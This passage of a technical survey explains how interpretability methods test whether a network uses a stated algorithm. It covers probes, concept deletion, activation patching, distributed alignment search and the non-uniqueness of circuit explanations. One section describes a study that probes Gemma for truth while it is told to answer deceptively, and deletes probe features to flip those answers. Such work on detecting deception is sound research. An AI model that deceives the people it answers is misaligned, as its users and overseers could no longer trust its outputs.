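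The refit problem does not affect the result for attention links, because blocking a link does not rely on a probe. The result shows that the network needs information that passes from the opening bracket to the position where it predicts the closing one. But a link can carry any information about the opening bracket, so comparing the link's 0.967 with the zero for depth does not compare one variable with another.

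### Taking a truth probe apart

A probe's direction can also mix parts the network uses with parts it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues tested this in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct (*Decodability is Not Causality*, September 2026). They gave the model factual statements and told it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". Their probe was a direction at layer 20 that separates true statements from false ones.

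Deleting the whole direction flipped 18% of the model's answers. To find out which parts were responsible, they used a sparse autoencoder to approximate each activation as a sum of features:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ that depends on the input. The 16,384 features were ranked by how closely dᵢ aligns with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer is to small changes in fᵢ. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

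Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Deleting equally large sets of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random sets flipped 1%. Deleting the probe-only features affected the probe's reading more than deleting the shared ones did.

Choosing features partly by their influence on the answer does not guarantee this result, since the 16 features ranked highest by influence alone flipped only 5% of answers. The gap between shared and probe-only features shrank when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, and probe-only features 8.5%. The study covers one model and one layer, so it is unclear how general the pattern is.

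Deletion can also flip answers by biasing the model towards one answer, without making it honest. In one test with 16 shared features, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

### What deletion can miss or damage

The information may remain in a non-linear form even when every linear probe fails. After Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from word embeddings with 35 rounds of nullspace projection, a linear classifier scored 49.3%, but a small non-linear network still scored 85.0%. A network's later layers are also non-linear, so they may be able to use the information that is left. For example, LEACE would delete nothing from the four-bit network's raw input, yet the network's first layer computes B1 from that input.

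The network can also recover a deleted property from elsewhere. When Elazar and colleagues deleted information about 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes at later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal, provided the input words were unmasked. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports that after LEACE removed a measure of an object's spatial extent, one more attention step made it almost as readable as before. Attention can bring in information from other tokens, where the deletion may have left it intact. A small drop in performance may therefore mean only that the network has another source for the property.

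Deletion can also make a network appear to use a property it ignores, if the probe relies on a correlated property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that probes gave some weight to other features even in a setting designed to favour the right ones. For example, a probe for D1 trained only on the eight four-bit inputs where B1 and D1 agree may divide its weight evenly among h1, h2, h5 and h6. Deleting that direction makes the network wrong on four of the eight inputs, although D1 has no effect on its answers. A random control wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the deletion removes something the network uses.

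Suppose none of this goes wrong, and the experimenter deletes B1 alone from the four-bit network. Its accuracy falls to 50%, as expected if the network runs algorithm M, which compares B1 with B2. But this result would also fit an algorithm that goes through the bits one by one, tracking whether the number of ones so far is even. After two bits, its running value is the same as B1, and it never computes B2. If that value were fixed at 1, the two algorithms would give the same answer as each other on each of the sixteen inputs. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to intervene on a variable that only one of them has, and replace its value with another instead of deleting it.

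## Swapping values between inputs to test a stated algorithm

Replacing a variable's value is more informative than deleting it, because each algorithm then implies a particular output. Researchers take the new value from a run on another input, copying the relevant part of that run's activation into the run they are testing. They then compute the remaining layers and check whether the output is the one the algorithm implies. This method is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching.

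### Two swaps in the four-bit network

The test has five steps:

1. State the algorithm as a set of variables and the functions that connect them.
2. Choose which part of the activations stands for each variable.
3. Pick two inputs, a base and a source. Work out what the algorithm would output for the base if the variable under test had its value from the source.
4. Run the network on the source and save the chosen part of its activation. Then run it on the base, but overwrite that part with the saved values.
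5. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's prediction.

Algorithm M compares neighbouring bits. On the base input 0001, B1 is 1 and B2 is 0, so the output is 0. On the source input 0111, B1 is 0. Replacing B1 in the base run with this value makes B1 and B2 equal, so under M, the output should change to 1.

In the network, h1 and h2 represent B1. Their values are (0, 0) on the base and (0, 1) on the source, so after the swap the first four units are (0, 1, 0, 1). In the second layer, k1 and k2 are 0, and k3 and k4 are 1. So y = ReLU(−1.98) = 0, and the network's answer is 1, as M predicts.

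R compares the first bit with the third and the second with the fourth. With base 0001 and source 0010, D1 is 1 on the base and 0 on the source, and D2 is 0 on the base, so R also predicts that the swap changes the output to 1. The swap changes the idle units h5 and h6 from (0, 0) to (0, 1), but their outgoing weights are zero, so the output y stays at 0.01 and the answer stays at 0. A linear probe reads B1 and D1 equally well from this layer, but only B1 passes the swap test.

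Swaps also help distinguish M from the algorithm that goes through the bits one by one, which shares B1 with M but has no B2. Swapping h3 and h4 changes the output exactly as M predicts for B2, on every pair of inputs. Instead of B2, the bit-by-bit algorithm needs a value for whether the first three bits contain an even number of ones. No part of the first layer can represent that value, because it differs between 0000 and 1111, while every unit in the layer is zero on both.

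### Scoring the swaps

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. The four-bit task has 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of base and source inputs. Swapping B1 gives the output M predicts for all 256 pairs, so the accuracy is 100%.

Swapping D1 in the idle units scores 50%, even though it never changes the network's output. In half of the pairs, the base and source inputs have the same D1, so R correctly predicts no change. In the other 128 pairs, R predicts a change that doesn't happen, so the score is 0%. Interpreting an accuracy therefore requires knowing what a swap with no effect would score on the same pairs.

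A perfect score on every possible swap would establish causal abstraction. Geiger and colleagues define this relation with two translations: τ turns states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(result of the network under i) = result of the algorithm under ω(i).

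Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. M meets this condition in the four-bit network, including when B1 and B2 come from two different sources. Trained networks rarely meet it exactly, so researchers report the accuracy as a matter of degree.

Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing in 2022. It also copies activations between inputs, but the network should perform about as well as before if the proposed explanation is right. The method replaces the activations that are supposed to represent a variable with those from a random input on which the variable has the same value. Activations that are irrelevant under the explanation can come from any input.

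M passes this test too, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) in h1 and h2 both mean that B1 is 0, and exchanging one for the other changes no answers. If the claim is instead that the network runs R in the idle units, h1 to h4 count as irrelevant, so the test fills them with values from a random input, and the network is then right only half the time. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, places causal scrubbing on the border between testing a simplified model of a network and measuring the effect of selected components.

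### Finding a variable that is spread over many units

In the four-bit network, each variable of M has its own units. We have no reason to expect training to produce this arrangement, and a researcher who swaps the wrong units can reject an algorithm that the network does run.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network receives two numbers, each 0 or 1, and has to answer "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden layer rotates the input by 20 degrees:

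```
h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2      h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2
output = h1 + h2 − 1.8      (true if above zero)
```

The algorithm stores the two inputs as separate variables and then combines them with "and". Suppose h1 stands for the first input. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), the algorithm predicts "true" after the swap. But h1 becomes 0.60 and h2 stays at 0.94, so the network outputs −0.26, which means "false".

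Rotating the hidden layer back by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates that equal x1 and x2. Swapping the first coordinate and then undoing the rotation gives a hidden layer of (0.60, 1.28), an output of 0.08, and the answer "true". With these coordinates, the same algorithm passes every swap.

Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically. For a variable that occupies k dimensions, it learns a matrix R whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length one. A swap then replaces only the part of the base activation that lies along those directions:

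h′ = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base).

The network's weights stay fixed while training adjusts R to make the network's output after the swap match the algorithm's prediction. Researchers then measure how often the two match on new pairs of inputs. They choose the number of dimensions, k, usually by trying several values. A later version of the method, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns k as well.

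Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried the method on a network trained on the psychology test that M comes from, which uses two pairs of objects. The search found directions for M's two intermediate variables with 100% accuracy, which no grouping of individual units had reached.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues also obtained 100% on a language task, for a variable that records whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But they could divide the directions for this variable into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The swap had therefore moved the identities of both words together, and the network might not yet have computed their relation. In the task with pairs of objects, they could not divide the variables this way. Even a perfect score may therefore not show whether the network has computed a variable or only stored the values needed to compute it. Similarly, a linear probe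 can read the sum of two digits from separate copies of them.

### How Llama adds months

A language model could use at least two methods to work out which month comes six months after August. Earlier studies had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, and that small transformers trained on modular addition use circles to calculate. A model might therefore move six steps around a circle of twelve months and arrive at February. Or it might convert August to 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. Only the second method has an intermediate variable with the value 14.

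Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, compared these hypotheses in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They gave it questions about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, and plain sums such as "6+8=". For the months task, they used distributed alignment search to look for the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer at the last token of the prompt, in all 32 layers. They did the same for the other tasks. Each search used 3,584 pairs of prompts for training and 512 for testing, all from prompts that the model answered correctly.

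Suppose the source is "six months after October" and the base is "two months after April". Swapping the source's starting month into the base should make the model answer December, two months after October. The decisive changes came in the MLP of layer 18, the part of the transformer layer that processes each token separately. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy there, in percent.

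| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Amount to add, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4 | 97.5 | 85.2 |
| Weekdays | 98.7 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| Hours | 94.0 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Plain addition | 61.7 | 63.8 | 96.6 |

After the MLP, the accuracy for the starting month drops by about 80 points. This suggests that the MLP combines the two inputs into a result. The swaps could not separate the two numbers nearly as well in plain addition.

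These scores fit both hypotheses, because adding numbers and moving around a circle each combine a month with an amount. To tell the hypotheses apart, Feucht and colleagues swapped results between tasks. If the model computes 14 for "six months after August", copying that result into a plain addition prompt should make the model output 14. If it computes February directly, the copied activation contains no 14.

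Copying values from month questions into addition prompts produced the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases. This figure counts answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14, as correct. Feucht and colleagues think these errors may occur because month questions never involve the hundreds digit. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 led to different numbers, although both sums correspond to March. The model never output the name of a month, so the swap was not just carrying over the original answer. Even when the model had answered the month question wrongly, the swap produced the correct sum 63% of the time, such as 30 for "twenty months after October".

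The reverse swap also worked. Copying the result of "6+8=" into a month question tended to produce February. Accuracy after the swap was at least 40% on all three cyclic tasks, and for months it was close to the model's normal accuracy. The model's mistakes also suggest that it doesn't move around a circle, which should be equally easy whatever the sum. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% of them when the sum was higher.

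Feucht and colleagues call the mechanism base-10 addition because of how the model represents the sum. They trained linear probes on plain addition to predict the sine and cosine of 2πn/T, where n is the sum and T is a period. The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, but the researchers found no sign that 7, 12 or 24 played a special role. A period of 10 records the last digit, and a period of 2 records whether the sum is odd or even. Changing activations along these probes' directions also steered the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours, but the changes had to be ten times the normal size and failed on some prompts.

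They then found 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP, about 0.2% of the total, that write to the directions for the sum. Setting these to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. On month questions with up to twelve months to add, accuracy fell from 81% to 37%, where guessing would give 8%. Setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero instead left accuracy at 86% on addition and 78% on months.

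The evidence is weakest for weekdays. The swaps gave sensible results only if Monday counted as 5, a value Feucht and colleagues inferred from those same results, but the steering experiment worked best with Saturday as 0. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. They also did not study how it turns 14 into February, or whether it subtracts in the same way. For months, the swaps between tasks are strong evidence for an intermediate sum, because the circle hypothesis doesn't explain why an activation from a month question would produce 14.

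### Swaps through a dormant pathway

A learned direction can also pass a swap test by making the network work in a way it normally doesn't. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden units and output are

h = (x, 0, x)      y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3.

The number reaches the output through h3. The unit h1 also contains x, but h1 has no effect on the output. The unit h2 can affect the output, but it is dormant, meaning it has the same value on every input.

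With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping h3 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. The source and base also differ by 4 in h1 and by 0 in h2, and swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead spreads this difference over both units. The hidden activation becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. This swap succeeds without changing h3 because the difference in h1 has switched on h2.

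Makelov and colleagues found something similar in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model had to end a sentence with the name of the recipient. For example, if Mary and John go to a store and John then gives someone milk, the right answer is "Mary". The variable to swap was the order of the two names in the first part of the sentence, and swapping it should make the model give "John" a higher probability than "Mary". Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction inside the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

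For each direction, they also removed the part that should have no effect on later processing. In the MLP, this is the part that the outgoing weights map to zero. In the residual stream, it is the part that three attention heads known to copy the name do not read. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

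| What the swap replaces | Reduction in preference (%) | Answers that change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same without its unread part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| The whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same without its unread part | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |

The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect when the unread part is removed, and swapping the whole MLP activation has no useful effect. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They concluded that a successful swap along a learned direction isn't enough to show that the network uses that direction.

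Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the check also rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, they split the direction of h3 into a part that the output weights cancel and a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with only the second part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, although the network does pass the number through h3.

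The 1.8 depends on leaving that part shorter than length one. Wu and colleagues thought that rescaling it would make the loss even larger, but a swap along the rescaled direction gives exactly 5. The suspicious direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5 when treated the same way. With a single output, the part that the weights read always lies along the same line, so the check can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network. This problem doesn't affect the comparison in GPT-2, where the MLP has hundreds of outputs.

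Their objection to the measurements is stronger. The swap in the MLP changed only 4.2% of answers, and Wu and colleagues would take such a score as a failure to find the variable. They point out that the reduction in preference can look large without changing the model's answer. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead over the wrong name halves, but it is still the more likely name. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so a component that shifts the preference by half matters even if it changes few answers alone.

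In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues tried to change the facts that a larger GPT-2 model recalled, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, by swapping values along a direction. The swaps often changed the answer, but they trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction only has to return the source input's answer, so its success is not evidence of an interesting algorithm.

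Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion", because a dormant pathway is part of what a network can do. But a claim about the network's algorithm concerns what it does on ordinary inputs, so swapping the whole component is still a useful check. If that has no effect, there must be another explanation for why swapping one direction inside the component works.

Swaps often create activations that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* with activations that fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the rightmost point and the second from the topmost point gives a point √2·r from the centre, which is outside the disc. They also measured how far activations shifted from natural ones under three common methods, including distributed alignment search with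 a learned number of dimensions.

Grant and colleagues regard a shift as harmless if it has no effect on later layers, and as potentially misleading if it activates a hidden pathway. The first swap in the four-bit network is harmless because, although it leaves h2, h4 and the idle unit h8 all at 1, which never happens on a real input, nothing uses h8. To reduce the risk in trained networks, during the search Grant and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the swapped activations closer to natural ones. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty reduced the shifts without lowering the accuracy of the swaps.

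### What a score covers

According to Wu and colleagues, an accuracy of 100% means the algorithm is a faithful explanation of the network under the interventions the researchers performed. The score therefore applies only to the variables, places in the network and inputs they tested.

The choice of inputs can decide the result. Suppose someone tests R on the four-bit network using only the eight inputs where D1 equals B1, and aligns h1 and h2 with D1, and h3 and h4 with D2. D2 also equals B2 on these inputs, so R scores 100% on all 64 pairs, even though the network runs M. With all sixteen inputs, the same alignment scores 50%. A low score is also limited evidence, because it rejects only the combination of the algorithm and the alignment map that the researchers tried.

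Asiaee's paper, from July 2026, proposes that researchers state these choices in advance and report how uncertain the score is. The score then becomes an estimate of an average over a stated distribution of inputs and swaps. If n independent swaps give an estimated accuracy, then with probability at least 1 − δ it is within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true average. For 512 swaps and 95% confidence, this is 6 percentage points. Applied to the Llama study, it would make the gap between 85% for months and 98% for weekdays too large to put down to chance, if the test pairs were independent. Feucht and colleagues also report the best of several subspace sizes, which makes their scores somewhat optimistic unless the interval allows for that choice.

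This formula assumes researchers fix the number of swaps beforehand. If they keep checking the result and stop when it looks good, the stated confidence is too high. Asiaee therefore uses intervals that remain valid however often one checks. Intervals that account for the observed variation required 10 to 30 times fewer swaps than simpler ones to confirm a high score. Researchers may also concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail, provided they weight the results to match the original distribution.

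Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits, including one that kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer. This version agreed with the original network 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being part of a swap, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. A figure such as "99% accuracy" therefore means little unless the kind of swap is also reported.

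Asiaee notes that better estimates do not show whether the chosen algorithm captures the network's causal structure. More swaps on the eight inputs above would make R's score of 100% more certain, but they would not show whether only one algorithm can score 100% on all sixteen inputs.

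## Proofs and exhaustive searches: how many algorithms fit one network

More than one algorithm can score 100%, even on all sixteen inputs, and the number that can depends on which alignment maps researchers allow. The maps so far have only picked out units or rotated the activations. If a map may rearrange activations in any way, algorithm R passes every swap in the four-bit network, even though the network runs M.

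### Making R fit the four-bit network

Across the sixteen inputs, the first layer (including the idle units) has eight different activation patterns. Each corresponds to one row of the earlier table, which pairs an input with the input obtained by flipping all its bits. R's variables D1 and D2 each have the same value for both inputs in a given row, so the row number is enough to look them up.

Suppose the new map describes each activation by two coordinates, p for D1 and q for D2, which both equal the row number. The base input 0001 is in row 2, so its coordinates are (2, 2). The source input 0010 is in row 3, so its coordinates are (3, 3). Swapping D1 gives (3, 2).

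No input has these coordinates, so the map can turn them back into any activation that no input produces. D1 is 0 on the source and D2 is 0 on the base, so R predicts that the answer after the swap is 1. The map must therefore produce an activation that makes the network answer 1. One such activation has h5 at 0.5 and every other unit at zero, which makes y zero. For a swap where R predicts 0, the map can set h1 to 0.5 and every other unit to zero, which makes y 0.005.

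Of the 64 pairs of row numbers, eight occur on real inputs, and the map needs a separate activation for each of the other 56. These activations are easy to find because the idle units can take any value without changing the answer. With the table filled in, R scores 100% on all 256 pairs of base and source. But whoever fills in the table has to work out R's answer 56 times, so the algorithm is in the map rather than the network.

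The trick fails without the idle units. There, the first layer is zero on both 0000 and 0011, so swaps from these two sources have the same result. But on the base 0001, R predicts 0 after a swap of D1 from 0000 and 1 after a swap from 0011, so no map can produce both answers.

### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm for the task it solves if the alignment maps can be arbitrarily complex. Each layer has its own alignment map, a function that turns an activation into new coordinates. The function's inverse turns these coordinates back into an activation after a swap.

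The proof relies most on two of its assumptions. Input-injectivity means that different inputs never produce the same activation at any layer, so the network never loses information about its input. Output-surjectivity means that at every layer, for each possible output, some activation would make the network give that output. The proof also assumes that the network solves the task and that one could list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts. Finally, it assumes that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.

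The proof goes through the network layer by layer. Injectivity makes it possible to choose coordinates that each identify the whole input, as p and q both identify the row. There are always enough real numbers to do this, because they outnumber the items in any list. Each variable of the algorithm can then be looked up from its own coordinate. After a swap, the coordinates come from different inputs and form a combination that the map has not yet assigned to an activation. Surjectivity guarantees that some activation produces the output the algorithm predicts, and the map assigns the combination to that activation.

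Sutter and colleagues also proved that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy injectivity. Surjectivity can fail because some language models have tokens that they can never output, though this seems rare in practice. The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists. Building it requires complete knowledge of the network and of every possible swap, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting.

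### Passing swap tests without training

To test whether such maps can be learned from data, Sutter and colleagues repeated the distributed alignment search with three kinds of map. The first only selected units, the second rotated the activations, and the third was a reversible neural network, which can bend the activation space.

They first used the task with two pairs of objects, in a network with three layers of 16 units. With rotations, the accuracy of M, one of the algorithms they tested, fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest looking for B1 and B2 in the earlier layers. With ten-layer reversible maps, accuracy was close to perfect at every layer, so this apparent evidence about location disappeared. On an untrained network, the most complex maps still scored over 80% at the first layer. Simpler maps scored higher as training went on.

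Another algorithm stored a copy of the first object and then computed the answer in a single step. It stayed near 50% with every kind of map. If the theorem's assumptions hold, a perfect map exists here too, and further tests suggested that the activations identified the first object, so the reversible networks were probably too small to learn the map.

The language experiments used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. As in the earlier example with Mary and John, the model had to name the recipient in a sentence, and the algorithm had one variable for the order of the names. Only the 160-million and 410-million models learned the task. But reversible maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained, randomly initialised models of every size.

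These models violate the assumption that the network solves the task. They can still pass because the score is based on the network's outputs after a swap, and the map helps choose which activation the later layers receive in that swap.

The largest model began to master the task at around step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer map was almost perfect before and throughout training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect later, and linear maps came close only once training was complete. Simpler maps therefore worked better as training progressed, which the best score alone would not show.

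### The same dilemma as with probes

A flexible probe can compute a property from any activation that identifies the input, and a flexible alignment map can compute the steps of an algorithm in the same way. A perfect score reveals little about the network in either case. Some of the remedies for probes also apply to swap methods. Sutter and colleagues note that Arora, Jurafsky and Potts had already applied control tasks, which use random labels, to these methods in 2024.

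Restricting probes and maps to linear functions avoids the trivial results, but it assumes that the network encodes its variables linearly. A linear search can miss a variable that is encoded non-linearly, but there is no agreed limit on how complex non-linear maps may be. The linear assumption has some support, since Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do.

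The experiments cannot easily settle whether the model's encoding is linear, because choosing a kind of map means assuming an answer. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's performance more closely than that of non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to treat this as evidence for linear encoding but could not justify the inference formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so even they may have performed part of the computation.

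*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) suggests another way to choose probes. Reversibly rotating, stretching or shifting the activations preserves their structure, so a family of probes should be able to find the same things before and after. Linear and quadratic probes both meet this condition, and quadratic ones can separate an inner shell from an outer one. But a large neural network with an unrestricted first layer also meets it, so the condition alone doesn't prevent a probe from doing the computation itself.

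### Which maps explain anything

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a version of this problem much earlier. They argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, practically anything implements practically any computation. A common reply was that the causal relations between the physical states must also match those between the computational states. Geiger and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of causal abstraction. They regard the theorem as a stronger version of the old argument because its maps meet the requirement.

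They accept that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives real control over the network's output. But they deny that a true claim of implementation always explains what the network does.

They illustrate the difference with a model that has two intermediate variables, B1 and F. The model computes F from all four bits in a single step and copies it to the output, while B1 affects nothing. Since F is 1 exactly when B1 equals B2, one can recover B2 by comparing B1 with F. Rewriting the model with B2 in place of F gives it the structure of M. However, setting B1 to 0 in the rewritten model requires both overwriting B1 in the original and replacing the original's rule for F with one that gives 1 when the third and fourth bits differ. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under corresponding interventions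 doesn't show where the system represents each variable.

Geiger and colleagues judge explanations by whether they predict new behaviour. Researchers observe a network on only a small sample of inputs, but they often want to know how it will behave on others or after further training. Suppose a network has learned the task with two pairs of objects, and one pair is then replaced by arrows that point up or down. If the network runs M in a general way, the part that represents whether shapes match should also represent whether the arrows match, and the rest of M should work as before. A table like the one that made R fit has no entries for arrows, so it can't be used to predict how the network will handle them.

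Some evidence suggests that this criterion separates useful maps from trivial ones. A map that Sutter and colleagues trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with other names. According to Geiger and colleagues, Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that variables located with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task. If the task is to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, a variant might give the price in Turkish lira.

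For the algorithm that copies the first object, even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the maps that the theorem guarantees. Geiger and colleagues also report this failure without limiting it to that algorithm, but for the other algorithms, the learned maps were often near perfect and worked on held-out pairs of inputs. So neither the difficulty of learning nor an ordinary held-out test rules out trivial maps. The test needs a new kind of input. Researchers would still have to choose which new inputs are fair, and two maps could generalise equally well.

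### Counting the explanations of XOR

Restricting the map does not guarantee a unique explanation either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough that they could list and test every candidate explanation. The candidates were made of logic gates, and the researchers assigned each gate to particular units without rotating or bending the activations.

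They distinguish two strategies. The algorithm-first strategy starts with a stated algorithm and searches the network for its variables, as the swap tests in the last section do. The circuit-first strategy first searches for a circuit, a part of the network that produces the behaviour by itself, and then tries to work out what the circuit's units compute.

The network in the main example has two inputs, two hidden layers with three units each, and one output. It learned XOR, and different algorithms can compute even a function this simple. One algorithm computes "A or B" and "A and B", then checks that only the first is true. Another computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then checks whether either is true. There are 56 different formulas for XOR that use up to three steps of AND, OR and negation.

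For the circuit-first strategy, Méloux and colleagues deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and kept the circuits that still computed XOR without error. They then listed, layer by layer, every logic gate consistent with each unit's activations. For the algorithm-first strategy, they took two algorithms and tried all ways of assigning the intermediate gates to groups of units. An assignment counted if every swap gave the predicted output.

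| Strategy | What passed | Perfect explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 85 circuits, with about 536 interpretations each | 45,543 |
| Algorithm first | Both algorithms, in several places each | 159 |

When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one valid assignment of an algorithm to units, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit figures are lower bounds because the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network.

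The circuits are easier to dismiss than the 159 algorithm-first results. Two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection, and the circuit test runs each one with the rest of the network deleted, so it shows what the circuit can do alone, not what it contributes to the whole. The algorithm-first results come from swaps in the complete network. But XOR has only four inputs, and so only 16 pairs of base and source, which gives a wrong algorithm few chances to fail.

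When a network of fixed size had to learn several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly with each added gate, up to four. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves a compatible result about two networks whose activations match in two adjacent layers, up to a linear transformation and a shift. If the task is hard enough, the networks must also match unit by unit, apart from changes of scale.

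### Alternative circuits in language models

Nobody can list all the candidates in a large model. Méloux and colleagues took a step toward larger models with a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a general reason to expect alternative circuits. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with the size of a model that some very different sets of connections must add up to nearly the same final activation. If the model's top answer leads by a large enough margin, the small difference in activation doesn't change the output. This proves that such circuits exist, but not that the usual search methods will find them.

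Recent experiments suggest that alternative circuits sometimes lead to different explanations of a model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs to Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters while keeping the task the same. The circuit search returned structurally different circuits, but these were functionally interchangeable, so the differences did not reflect different mechanisms. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), the alternative circuits were not interchangeable, and choosing one over another would change the account of what the model does.

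*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports tests on pretrained language models from three families. The study tested every subset of each group of neurons that a researcher might present as the explanation of an answer. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and rarer when it was high. Removing neurons by setting them to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with those from other inputs.

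### Living with several explanations

Méloux and colleagues do not insist that an explanation be unique. One can instead accept every explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or lets people control it. They compare this with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results.

On any view, it can be harmless for several algorithms to fit one network. In the four-bit network, M scores 100%, and so does a shorter algorithm that computes B1 and then gets the answer in one step from B1 and the last two bits. The shorter algorithm just leaves out a detail. But M and R imply different results when someone changes an intermediate value, so accepting both would mean giving up the idea that either describes how the network arrives at its answer.

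Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. For those who want a single explanation, they recommend stricter criteria, such as accounting for all of the network's states and giving causal evidence that the parts left out don't matter. These criteria would count against any explanation of the four-bit network that puts R in the idle units and ignores h1 to h4.

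### Learning speed as evidence

Other tests use evidence beyond the behaviour that the algorithm is supposed to explain. In *Using transfer learning to identify a neural network's algorithm*, Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025) propose retraining a network on new tasks and measuring how quickly it learns each one. For example, a network could compute 2x + 2 by doubling and then adding two, or by adding one and then doubling. To compute 3x + 2 instead, the method that doubles first has to change only its multiplier, while the other has to change both numbers. For 3x + 3, it is the other way round. Networks that give identical answers could therefore differ in how fast they learn the two new functions.

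In a toy experiment, Morrison and colleagues used learning speed to show that networks can compute the same arithmetic function with different algorithms. They also used it to show that image classifiers can differ in how they sort ellipses by a combination of two properties, such as area and circularity. Some detected the two properties separately, and others detected them jointly. Neither decoding nor comparing activations revealed the difference in either experiment. Comparing weights also failed to reveal it in the arithmetic experiment.

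A related kind of test measures a network's inductive bias by giving it a few examples that fit many possible rules and checking which rule it tends to apply to new inputs. If the network uses a particular algorithm, that algorithm's intermediate variables should make some rules easier for it to learn than others.

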